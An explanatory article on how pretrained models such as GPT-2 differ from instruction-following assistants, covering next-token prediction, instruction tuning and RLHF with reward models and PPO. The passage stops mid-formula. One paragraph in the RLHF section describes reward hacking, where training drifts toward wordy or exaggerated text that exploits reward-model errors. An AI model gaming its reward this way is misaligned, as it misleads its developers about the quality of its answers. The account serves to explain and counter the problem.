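# From GPT-2 to instruction-following models: what instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback each contribute

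## What does a model that has only been pretrained, such as GPT-2, do with a request?

A large language model is a neural network that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, is an early and well-documented example. OpenAI trained it only to predict text from the web. The chat assistants of 2026, such as ChatGPT and Claude, begin the same way, but their developers then train them further to respond to people. GPT-2 often follows a question with other text instead of the answer an assistant would usually give.

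Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. A base model is one that has only been pretrained, such as GPT-2 as OpenAI released it. Post-training is all later training that shapes how a model responds to users. One kind, instruction tuning, continues the training on requests paired with good responses. Another kind, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to produce responses that people, or a model of their judgements, rate higher.

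### Predicting the next token

Before GPT-2 processes any text, a separate program splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), who introduced GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, built this vocabulary by starting with the 256 possible bytes and merging sequences that often occur together. A common word becomes a single token and a rare one becomes several. The network receives only these tokens, not the letters within them. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains that this is why language models until recently miscounted the r's in "strawberry".

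The model treats the probability of a whole text as a product of small steps. For a text of tokens s₁ to sₙ,

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. During training, the network processes real text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each of the 50,257 possible tokens. The loss at that position, the cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability assigned to the actual next token. The loss is about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token at each position. The loss does not measure whether a continuation is true or whether it would be useful to a person who had typed the text before it.

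The model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token. It produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding rule picks one. The program adds that token to the text and runs the network again, until it reaches a special end marker or a length limit. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token and tends to produce repetitive text. Temperature sampling divides the network's raw scores by a number τ, then draws a token at random from the resulting probabilities. A τ below 1 favours the likely tokens more strongly, while a τ above 1 spreads the probability more evenly. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. These rules change how varied the text is without changing the model's weights.

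GPT-2 is a transformer, a network design in which each token's representation draws on the tokens before it. Radford and colleagues trained four sizes, from 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to 1,542 million, and called only the largest GPT-2. It could take in 1,024 tokens at a time. For training data, they collected pages linked from the forum site Reddit, keeping only links with at least three "karma" points as a rough sign that someone had found the page worthwhile. After cleaning, the collection, called WebText, held slightly over 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. They removed Wikipedia because many test sets draw on it.

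The samples impressed people at the time. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement accompanying the paper, described the model as "chameleon-like" because its output followed the style and content of the prompt. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half the samples were reasonable. Others repeated themselves, changed topic abruptly or described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. OpenAI initially withheld the full model because it feared misuse, and released the four sizes one by one, ending with the largest in November 2019.

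### What happens to a question

Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", GPT-2 estimates what text would come next in documents like those it was trained on. In some of them, such as FAQ pages or dialogues, "Paris" comes next. In others, such as geography quizzes or school worksheets, the next line is a question about the capital of Germany. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 per cent of such pages continue with another question, 25 per cent with the answer and the rest with something else. A perfect predictor would reproduce those shares, so sampling from it would produce the answer one time in four, and always choosing the most likely continuation would never produce it. The model's output also becomes part of its input, so once it has generated the question about Germany, the text looks even more like a quiz and a third question becomes more likely.

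GPT-3, OpenAI's next model, had the same problem, even though it had more than a hundred times as many parameters. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes the problem to training the model to predict the next word rather than to do the task the user wants. In OpenAI's example, GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, and it wrote four more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. OpenAI chose this single output to show off a newer model, so it doesn't show how often GPT-3 responded this way. But Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at the company, told Kahn (2022) that GPT-3 "might well" do this, in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*.

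Much newer base models also continue a request instead of answering it. Barolo ran two versions of Ministral 3, a small model from the French company Mistral. The base version treated an instruction as text to complete, while the instruction-tuned version replied to it. The *LLM literacy series*, a set of university teaching pages, repeats the comparison with a larger Ministral and a user who feels overwhelmed at work. The temperature there was 0.1, at which the sampler nearly always picks the most likely token, so the base model's failure to offer advice is unlikely to be due to chance.

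When GPT-2 fails to say "Paris", it may lack the fact, or it may not have treated the text as a request for an answer. The failure alone does not show which, and GPT-2's results include failures of both kinds.

LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, shows the second kind of failure. GPT-2 initially scored 52.66%. Radford and colleagues found that most of its errors were valid continuations of the sentence but could not be its final word. The model had no indication that the sentence was about to end. They then added a crude filter that blocked common words that rarely end a sentence, and accuracy rose to 63.24%. The filter enforced a rule of the task without adding any knowledge about the passages.

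GPT-2 can also fail because it doesn't know the answer. The same researchers gave it questions after a series of solved examples, which made it clear that an answer should come next. GPT-2 correctly answered that Charles Darwin wrote *On the Origin of Species*, with a probability of 83.4%, but it also answered that California is the largest US state by land mass, with a probability of 59.2%. Both questions had the same layout, so the California error is unlikely to come from misreading the task.

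Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, call this ambiguity the "instruction-following confound" and think it undermines much research on how base models reason. A textbook may deliberately print a wrong answer and then explain the mistake. A base model trained on such pages can answer "C" to a multiple-choice question and then explain why C is wrong, but the scoring program checks only the "C". The model can also turn its answer into the start of another quiz question. To show that the problem arises in practice, Chan and colleagues gave 13 base models 7,600 logic prompts with a valid conclusion to draw, and 7,600 near-copies in which the matching conclusion was a fallacy. Most of the models completed both kinds with the same word pattern.

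The experiment supports the warning better than it supports the stronger claim that correct output from a base model is a coincidental by-product. GPT-2 was right on 63.1% of the 1% of factual questions where it was most confident, compared with about 4% of questions overall. If its correct answers were coincidental, accuracy would not rise with confidence like this. A fairer reading is that training a model to predict text rewards a good deal of knowledge, and that the prompt determines whether the model uses that knowledge to answer.

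### Getting work out of a base model

Because GPT-2 continues documents, a user who wants an answer has to write the beginning of a document in which the answer comes next. Radford and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect this to work. A system that handles many tasks must estimate p(output | input, task), and ordinary language can state the task as part of the text. The web also contains many accidental demonstrations of tasks. For example, an English article quotes a line that a Canadian politician wrote in French and adds "which translates as". To predict the next words well, a model has to learn some translation. They also argued formally that the loss for a supervised task is the language-modelling loss counted over only part of the sequence, so a perfect language model would also be perfect at the task. No real model is perfect, and they found that learning this way was much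 slower than learning from explicit supervision.

The best-known cue is "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", which people put in front of a summary. Radford and colleagues added it to the end of news articles and took the first three sentences GPT-2 wrote as the summary. For questions about a passage, they gave GPT-2 the passage, the conversation so far and "A:". *What Can a Generative Language Model Answer About a Passage?* (Summers-Stay, Bonial and Voss, 2021) later studied the same approach, in which the answer is the most likely continuation. The table gives GPT-2's results in 2019. F1, ROUGE and BLEU measure how much the model's words overlap with a human reference, on a scale from 0 to 100.

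| Task | Cue in the prompt | GPT-2 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | "A:" after the passage and conversation | 55 F1 | 89 for people |
| News summaries (CNN and Daily Mail) | "TL;DR:" after the article | 21.4 ROUGE (average) | 21.0 for three random sentences; 32.8 for the best system |
| English to French | example pairs joined by "=" | 5 BLEU | slightly more for word-by-word substitution |
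| French to English | example pairs joined by "=" | 11.5 BLEU | 33.5 for the best system without parallel texts |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | example questions with answers | 4.1% correct | 30 to 50% for systems that search documents |

Some of these results were remarkable for a model with no training on the task. GPT-2's reading score matched or beat those of three of four baseline systems trained on more than 127,000 examples, although it often used shortcuts, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the passage. It produced the French results after training on a data set with only about 10 megabytes of French. Its summaries were barely better than random sentences, but removing "TL;DR:" lowered the score by 6.4 points to 15.0, which is decent evidence that the cue changed the model's behaviour. Its 4.1% score on factual questions was poor, though Alec Radford,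 who had thought himself good at trivia, got only 14 out of 100 on the same test. The paper described GPT-2's performance as "still far from use-able" for practical applications.

People usually call all of these results "zero-shot", meaning that the model saw no examples of the task. That is misleading for translation and factual questions, because those prompts contained solved examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the GPT-3 paper, addresses this ambiguity by defining three terms: a zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many examples as fit, typically 10 to 100. By these definitions, GPT-2's 4.1% should be compared with GPT-3's few-shot score on Natural Questions (29.9%), not its zero-shot score (14.6%).

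GPT-3 made worked examples the standard way to use a base model, and its scores show how much the form of the prompt matters. On WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, it scored 14.4% with no example, 25.3% with one and 41.5% with many. On TriviaQA, the same model weights scored 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2%. Since the examples did not contain the answers to the test questions, most of the gain must come from showing what sort of answer should follow. Brown and colleagues suspected that the gain was larger on WebQuestions because its questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training data.

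Examples do not always help, though. On LAMBADA, one example lowered GPT-3's accuracy from 76.2% to 72.5%, while a larger set raised it to 86.4%. The larger set lowered the accuracy of the smallest model in the family by almost 20%. Examples also take up room in the prompt, and someone has to write them. OpenAI said users could "coax" GPT-3 with carefully engineered prompts.

### What else separates GPT-2 from an assistant of 2026

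It is tempting to put GPT-2 next to a current assistant and credit the whole gap to instruction tuning and RLHF. Too much else has changed for that:

- Size. GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters in 48 layers. GPT-3 had 175 billion in 96 layers a year later, and Meta's Llama 3.1 has a version with 405 billion in 126.
- Data. WebText's 40 gigabytes come to something like ten billion tokens. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion, and current models train on trillions, with code, books and academic papers added to the web pages.
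- Context length. GPT-2 takes 1,024 tokens, a couple of pages. GPT-5, from August 2025, already handled 400,000, counting input and output together.
- Mid-training. Many developers now end pretraining with a smaller, selected mix of data, heavy in mathematics and code and often including instructions and worked solutions. A base model of 2026 may therefore have seen a great many requests followed by good answers, which GPT-2 had met only by accident.
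- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program checks whether the model solved a mathematics or coding problem, and training reinforces what led to correct results. No human preference enters into it.
- Tools. An assistant can write a structured request for, say, a web search. The surrounding software runs the search and pastes the result into the context, so a correct answer need not come from the weights at all.
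- The product around the model. Chat services add standing instructions, safety filters and memory of earlier conversations.

Several of these could improve a reply to "What is the capital of France?" without any instruction tuning or RLHF. Comparing the base and post-trained versions of one model, as Barolo did with Ministral, gives much better evidence about post-training because size and pretraining data stay the same. But it doesn't show which part of post-training caused the difference, because developers usually apply several steps before releasing the post-trained version.

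## How does instruction tuning teach a model to answer instead of continuing the text?

Instruction tuning uses the same objective as pretraining but trains the model on different text. Each training document consists of a request, a good response and a marker that ends the response. In these documents, unlike on a quiz page, an answer always follows the question, so a model that predicts them well will answer. Developers also call the method supervised fine-tuning (SFT) when the responses are demonstrations of how the model should reply.

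### The training procedure

The developer first collects requests and responses, then uses a chat template to turn each pair into a single string of tokens. The template is a set of special markers that separate the user's text from the reply. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the online textbook *The RLHF Book*, describes three roles that a template usually marks. The system role holds the developer's standing instructions, such as the date or a tone to adopt, the user role holds the person's messages, and the assistant role holds the model's replies. One marker opens each message and names its role, and another closes it.

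When someone uses the finished model, the software puts the person's message into the same template and adds the marker that opens an assistant message. The model still continues the text, but in all the training examples, the text that followed this marker was a reply.

The markers have no meaning for a model that has not trained on them. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, produced gibberish when its prompts used the chat template. This complicates comparisons between base and tuned models. A base model may fail on a templated prompt because of the markers, even if it could answer the same question in plain text. But if it gets plain text instead, the two models no longer receive the same prompt.

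Training then lowers the loss on the response. Let x be the request, including its markers, and let y₁ to y_T be the tokens of the response, ending with the end-of-reply marker. For a model with weights θ, the loss is

L(θ) = −(1/T) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

where the model with weights θ supplies each probability. This is the same cross-entropy as in pretraining, averaged over fewer positions. The request affects every prediction because it is part of the input, but the training program leaves the request's own tokens out of the average. Developers call this prompt masking. They want a model that writes replies, and have no need for one that predicts what users will type. As *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) notes, the template's markers also tell the training program where the response begins.

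An invented example shows the arithmetic. The request is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference response has three tokens.

| Response token | Probability before tuning | Loss before | Probability after tuning | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| "." | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.7 | 0.36 |
| end-of-reply marker | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| Mean | | 1.84 | | 0.41 |

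Multiplying the three probabilities gives the chance of sampling exactly this response, which rises from 0.4% to about 29%. More than four fifths of the fall in loss comes from the first token, where the model either starts an answer or continues the quiz. The last token is the end marker. A base model may already use one to end a document, but a document can continue long after a question is answered. Instruction tuning puts the marker right after each complete reply, so the model learns to stop there instead of writing the user's next message.

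In a longer conversation, the developer has to choose which of the assistant's messages count toward the loss. Some training programs use only the last one, and others use all of them. Both leave out the user's messages.

Including the request in the loss sometimes works better than leaving it out. In *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, Shi (2025) trained models both ways on seven instruction data sets. Including the request helped most when requests were long and responses short, or when there were few training examples. On one small data set, it led to a higher loss on the training responses but a lower loss on new ones, so the model had probably memorised less.

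Developers also set a lower learning rate than in pretraining, so that the weights move less at each step and the model keeps what it has already learned. According to the RLHF Book, OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in instruction tuning, which is 30 times lower. The book's exercise for students trains the smallest OLMo 2 base model on human-written examples and prints its replies every 50 steps. At the start, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and writes malformed role markers. After a few hundred steps, it gives concise answers and stops.

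### Where the requests and responses come from

The early collections reused academic data sets. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, used 62 of them, covering tasks such as translation, sentiment classification and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For each data set they wrote ten templates that stated the task in ordinary language, such as a request for a translation into French. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review with a given sentiment. For classification tasks, they also listed the permitted answers at the end of the prompt. They trained a Google base model with 137 billion parameters on the mixture and called the result FLAN.

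FLAN's main contribution was a strict test of whether the training carried over to new kinds of task. Wei and colleagues sorted the data sets into 12 clusters by task type. For each cluster they tested, they trained a separate model on the other clusters. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they also left out the paraphrase data sets, because the two tasks are so similar.

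Without worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 data sets. It still won on 10 when only GPT-3 was given worked examples. These counts somewhat favor FLAN because they use whichever template did best on separate development data. The two models also had different pretraining, so comparing FLAN with its own base model is more informative. Tuning improved scores on most data sets, but only in the larger models Wei and colleagues tried. Adding more clusters to the training mixture generally raised scores further.

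The gain mostly disappeared on tasks that already had the form of an unfinished sentence or paragraph, where FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven data sets. This fits the previous section's account of base models, because an instruction adds little when the task is already to continue the text. FLAN's instruction tuning used about 250 million tokens (30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens), roughly one ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion in the base model's pretraining collection.

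Later data sets more closely resemble what people ask an assistant. The table compares the main kinds. Its figures for T0, Natural Instructions and Alpaca come from *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023), and its figure for Self-Instruct comes from *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025).

| Collection | Source of the requests and responses | Size |
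|---|---|---|
| FLAN | Academic data sets with ten templates each | 62 data sets |
| T0 | Academic data sets with 5 to 10 templates each | 39 training tasks |
| Natural Instructions (second version) | Academic tasks with written definitions and worked examples | 756 training tasks |
| No Robots | People wrote the requests and the responses | about 10,000 examples |
| Self-Instruct | A language model wrote both, starting from a few human-written tasks | 82,000 examples |
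| Alpaca | An OpenAI model wrote both, by a similar method | 52,000 examples |

Academic data sets are cheap to convert and often have a definite right answer, but many of those answers are a single label or a short phrase. Human-written demonstrations can cover letters, explanations and advice, but they require paying people to write each one. The Self-Instruct method avoids most of that cost by prompting a language model with a few example tasks to generate new tasks and responses, discarding near-duplicates, and repeating the process. A model trained on the results tends to pick up the style and mistakes of the model that generated them.

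Lambert (2026) recalls in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* how impressive Alpaca and similar models seemed in 2023. They were small but behaved much like ChatGPT. However, people judged them mostly by impression, and a model can pick up an assistant's manner from very little data. Even 1,000 examples change a base model's behaviour a great deal. For a while, human-written sets of about 10,000 examples gave the best open results. According to the book, large model-written sets now work best on most tasks, and a strong starting point takes about a million prompts. More data still helps after that, but the returns diminish quickly.

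### Do tuned models use the instruction?

A model can score better after instruction tuning without making much use of the instructions. Kung and Peng tested this by damaging the instructions in the training data. They used Natural Instructions, a dataset in which each prompt contains a definition of the task, worked examples and the item to process. Their main model was a version of Google's T5 with 770 million parameters.

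In one experiment they cut the definition down to a list of the permitted labels, and for tasks with free-text answers they removed it. Models trained and tested this way scored almost the same as models that had the full definitions. In another experiment they kept the definition but trained on examples with wrong answers in the right format. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training items per task, and a slight difference with 200.

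They then checked how much of the gain on classification tasks came from learning the answer format. Before tuning, T5 gave one of the permitted labels only 27% of the time, with 12.78% accuracy. After training on just one item per task, it gave a permitted label 97% of the time and its accuracy rose to 43%, about the same as picking a permitted label at random (42.6%). With 200 items per task, its accuracy reached 52%.

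A model can also score below its actual ability when it doesn't answer in the required format. T0 scored 34.03% on the same classification tasks, below random guessing, but it gave a permitted label only about 65% of the time. When Kung and Peng restricted its output to the permitted labels, its score rose to 51.31% with no change to its weights. A simple word filter similarly improved GPT-2's score on LAMBADA.

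These results are good evidence that models learn the format quickly and that benchmark gains can exaggerate what else they have learned. They are weaker evidence that models ignore the task description, because both of Kung and Peng's experiments left the model another way to work out the task. When they removed the definition, the prompt still contained two correct worked examples. When they corrupted the training example, they kept the definition.

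FLAN's prompts in the main tests had no worked examples, so the instruction had to identify the task. Wei and colleagues also trained two versions without instructions. One was trained on only inputs and outputs, and the other had the name of the task and data set before each input. Both did much worse than FLAN on new kinds of task. The first version was given unfamiliar instructions at test time, which could explain part of its drop. But the second version was also tested with names instead of instructions, as in training, and it still did much worse than FLAN.

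Alpaca also depends on the task description. Kung and Peng gave it one worked example and either the full or the reduced definition. On tasks with free-text answers, the reduced definition lowered its ROUGE-L score from 44.40 to 34.80, while classification accuracy fell by only 3.4 points. Free-text tasks allow many more possible outputs, so reducing the definition does more damage there. These results most likely mean that a tuned model learns the answer format first, and relies on the instruction more when the rest of the prompt does less to identify the task.

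### What changes inside the network

*From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) examines the influence of instruction words more directly. The researchers compared LLaMA, a base model from Meta, with Vicuna, a version of it tuned on conversations. For each word in a prompt, they estimated how much removing it would change the probability of each response word. An instruction word scored high if it influenced many words across the response instead of just one or two.

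Vicuna's scores were higher on all three sets of requests, at 1.13 against 0.94, 1.56 against 1.27, and 1.34 against 1.18. They were also higher when Vicuna followed the instruction, averaging 1.46 on one of the sets, against 0.93 when it did not. One prompt asked for the tone of an email. Both models began by repeating the email, but only Vicuna went on to analyse it.

That example also shows why the comparison is hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues measured each model on its own responses. If LLaMA just copies an email, the instruction will have little influence on most of the words it writes. The low score may then result from the failure rather than cause it.

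LLaMA reacts to instructions even before instruction tuning. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) compared how LLaMA and its instruction-tuned versions, Alpaca and Vicuna, distribute attention over a sentence with and without an instruction attached. The instruction changed LLaMA's attention mostly in the early layers, and the effect faded in the later ones. In Alpaca and Vicuna, the effect grew stronger in the later layers, which are closer to the choice of the next token. Tuning seems to take a signal that LLaMA already had and carry it further towards the output.

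Wu and colleagues also examined the weights. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens. In LLaMA's first eight layers, the researchers looked at the heads whose associations with a given verb had changed. For instruction verbs such as "write" and "classify", 66% of these heads had gained associations. For common verbs, 50% had, as one would expect if tuning had no particular effect on them. In the higher layers the difference was not statistically significant. The feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, changed only slightly. The share of their main concepts that suited writing tasks rose from 51.5% to 53.5%, while the share for translation fell by about one percentage point.

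In a stronger test, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, copied selected weights from tuned Llama models into the matching base models. For six simple requirements, such as writing in capital letters or avoiding commas, they checked whether the base model then formed the same internal signal as the tuned one. In the capital-letters task, individual neurons in the early layers did most to create the signal, attention heads in the middle layers collected it and passed it on, and neurons in later layers turned it into output. Restoring only the important heads recovered little, so the heads seem to depend on a signal that forms elsewhere.

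The broad pattern held across the six tasks, but the neurons involved overlapped only partly. Tuning may therefore make many related adjustments instead of adding one general mechanism for following instructions. The study covers only requirements for which the method found a clear signal. Meta's tuned Llama models had also received preference training, so the changes are not due to instruction tuning alone.

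Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, avoided that last problem by using models that had received only SFT. In the largest, with 32 billion parameters, a standard measure of similarity between the base and tuned versions stayed above 0.98 through layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the final layer. The weights also changed most near the output. This doesn't necessarily contradict Sun and colleagues' finding about early neurons, because the size of a change doesn't show how much it matters. Zhao and colleagues' training experiment also supports this distinction. When they adjusted only the middle layers, the model solved 37.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 28% when they used the same method on all layers.

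High similarity can also hide specific changes. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found that a model's internal activity looked nearly the same before and after SFT by one common measure, but differed considerably when broken down into separate features. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that an earlier method had made the opposite mistake, labelling many features as new in the chat version of Google's Gemma 2 when the base model already had them. With a corrected method, the paper still found some features specific to the chat version, which responded to template markers, false information, personal questions and different reasons for refusing a request.

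A tuned model can make more use of instructions and still reject false statements in its prompt. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave base and tuned versions of three small models false statements that contradicted what the models had learned in pretraining. The tuned versions rejected a short false statement far more often than the base versions, but the difference disappeared when the same claim came in a coherent passage with apparent evidence. The circuit that resolved conflicts between the prompt and pretrained knowledge was largely the same before and after tuning, which suggests that tuning changed how the model used existing parts rather than building new ones.

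### The limits of imitation

The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to each token of the reference response. The derivative of the loss with respect to a token's raw score is p − 1 for the reference token and p for every other token, where p is that token's current probability. Each update therefore pushes the reference token's score up and every other token's score down in proportion to p.

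Suppose the reference response is "Paris." and the model gives a probability of 0.30 to "The", which would begin "The capital of France is Paris." It gives 0.05 to "Lyon", which is wrong. The update pushes "The" down six times as hard as "Lyon", although "The" leads to a good answer. Other examples in the data will have full sentences as references and push the other way, so a large and varied data set reduces the problem, but no single update depends on whether an alternative was good or bad.

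The loss also gives every token the same weight, so in a reply about a medicine, the token that states the dose counts no more than a comma. If the reference answer contains a fact that the model never learned, the loss still rewards the model for stating it confidently. Zhao and colleagues review earlier work that found that forcing new knowledge into a model at this stage makes it invent more false statements.

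During instruction tuning, the model predicts each token from the earlier tokens of the reference reply, even where it would have written something else, so it isn't trained on text containing its own mistakes. In use, it predicts from the tokens it has already written, and one wrong word early in a reply can lead to text unlike anything in its training examples. The training program also never samples a full reply from the model, so it can't mark one as bad.

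Lambert describes instruction tuning as a per-token update that makes certain features of text more frequent, without negative feedback about which kinds of response to avoid. If a tuned model often adds a made-up detail to otherwise good answers, a developer using only instruction tuning can add more demonstrations without made-up details, but can't train against the bad answers.

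## What does reinforcement learning from human feedback add?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) lets developers train a model away from bad answers as well as towards good ones. The model writes several responses to the same request, people choose between them, and training makes the preferred kind of response more likely and the others less likely. For example, if people notice a made-up detail in one response and choose another, training directly discourages such details.

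The method is older than chat assistants. Lambert traces its modern form to 2017, when researchers trained programs to play Atari games by having people choose between clips of gameplay. OpenAI researchers applied it to GPT-2 in 2019 and used it to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022.

### Collecting comparisons

Developers usually start from an instruction-tuned model, because comparing two responses is of little use if neither answers the request. The model samples two or more responses to each request, at a temperature high enough to make them differ. A person then picks the best one or ranks them all. Ranking four responses gives six pairwise comparisons.

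*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) includes an example from PRISM, a data set of preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. When someone asked who the South African president was, one model answered only "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source because political positions can change. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. The two answers differ in accuracy, length and tone, but the data record only the choice, so a developer needs many comparisons to tell which differences matter.

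### The reward model

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every response the model writes during training, and there are far too many responses for people to judge. The developer therefore trains a second network, the reward model, to predict people's choices. It usually starts as a copy of the instruction-tuned model, with the layer that produces token probabilities replaced by one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), which is the score of response y to request x.

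To turn scores into predicted choices, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If two responses score 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1 and the chance that a person prefers the first is 73%. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores for the same request.

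Let y_w be the response the person chose and y_l the one they rejected. The loss for that comparison is

L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If the person chose the response with the score of 1.5, the loss is 0.31. If they chose the other response, it is 1.31. Each update raises the score of the chosen response and lowers the score of the rejected one. The adjustment is larger when the prediction was worse, proportional to 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Lambert notes that developers usually train on the comparisons only once because reward models easily overfit.

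The Bradley-Terry model assumes that everyone's choices reflect one underlying scale of quality, plus noise, but people often disagree for reasons other than noise. Suppose three people rank three responses as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no set of scores can reproduce all three majorities. Liu, Shi and Sun warn that combining the preferences of people with different values and expertise into one score can favour the majority's taste. The people in the data set would therefore probably choose a response that scores higher, but it may not be what a particular user wants.

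### The objective and its ideal solution

The developer now trains the language model to write responses that score higher. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives to the whole response y, and let π_ref be a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start. The training maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over responses that the model itself writes. The KL divergence is the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over those same responses. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. The number β sets how much each unit of divergence costs.

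Without this KL penalty, the model could drift towards responses that exploit errors in the reward model. The reward model learned from comparisons between responses from earlier models. As training changes the language model, its responses become less like those, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Training also favours high-scoring responses, so it tends to reinforce those that the reward model overrates. Developers call this reward hacking. According to Liu, Shi and Sun, it can produce repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated text that scores well but people judge to be poor. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons may not reveal the problem, because those comparisons also use responses from the earlier models.

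The objective has an exact solution, the best model that any training procedure could reach:

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Each response's starting probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove that π\* maximizes the objective, we can write the reward r as β log exp(r/β) and move it inside the logarithm of the KL term. The objective then equals β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π\*). Z(x) doesn't depend on the model being trained, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when the KL divergence is zero, which happens only if π equals π\*.

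Here is the solution for an invented request with only three possible responses.

| Response | Starting probability | Reward | Multiplier at β = 1 | New probability at β = 1 | Multiplier at β = 0.5 | New probability at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.38 | 7.39 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.34 | 54.6 | 0.66 |

C has the highest reward, but it started out rare, so at β = 1 the model still writes B slightly more often. Halving β gives the reward more weight, and C becomes the usual response. At β = 1, always writing C would score worse than leaving the model unchanged. The reward of 2 minus a penalty of 2.30 gives −0.30, compared with 0.50 for the unchanged model and 0.77 for the ideal solution.

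The formula multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that depends on its reward, so a response that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. In this ideal solution, RLHF only redistributes probability among responses the model could already write. This limit rules out few responses, because a language model gives almost every string of tokens some tiny probability, and a large enough factor can make a very rare response common.

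Training can reinforce a rare response only after the model produces it. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models only when they produced one exact film quotation. A model that initially did so about 3.5% of the time made no progress for some 40 training steps but eventually learned to produce it. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned. With an all-or-nothing reward, a model gets no signal if it doesn't sample the quotation. Clay and colleagues report that a graded reward, which gives partial credit for near misses, can teach behaviour that was almost absent at the start. A reward model's scores are also graded, so RLHF may avoid some of this difficulty, provided that the scores rise as responses get closer to the better one.

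### PPO

The formula for π\* can't be applied directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With GPT-2's vocabulary there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of just 20 tokens. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm in the first RLHF assistants, approaches the solution by trial and error. Each round has four steps:

1. The current model writes responses to a batch of requests.
2. The reward model scores each complete response, and the program subtracts the KL penalty token by token.
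3. Another network, the value model, estimates at each token how well the response was likely to do from there. Comparing this estimate with what the response went on to earn gives the token's advantage, which is positive if things turned out better than expected.
4. An update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

PPO's basic update for each token is the advantage times the gradient of the token's log-probability. Instruction tuning uses the same gradient, but on the tokens of a demonstration and always with a weight of +1. PPO uses tokens that the model generated, and their weight, the advantage, can be negative.

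Generating responses is expensive, so PPO makes several updates from each batch. This is risky, because the responses came from a slightly older version of the model. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and let A be its advantage. For each token, PPO maximises

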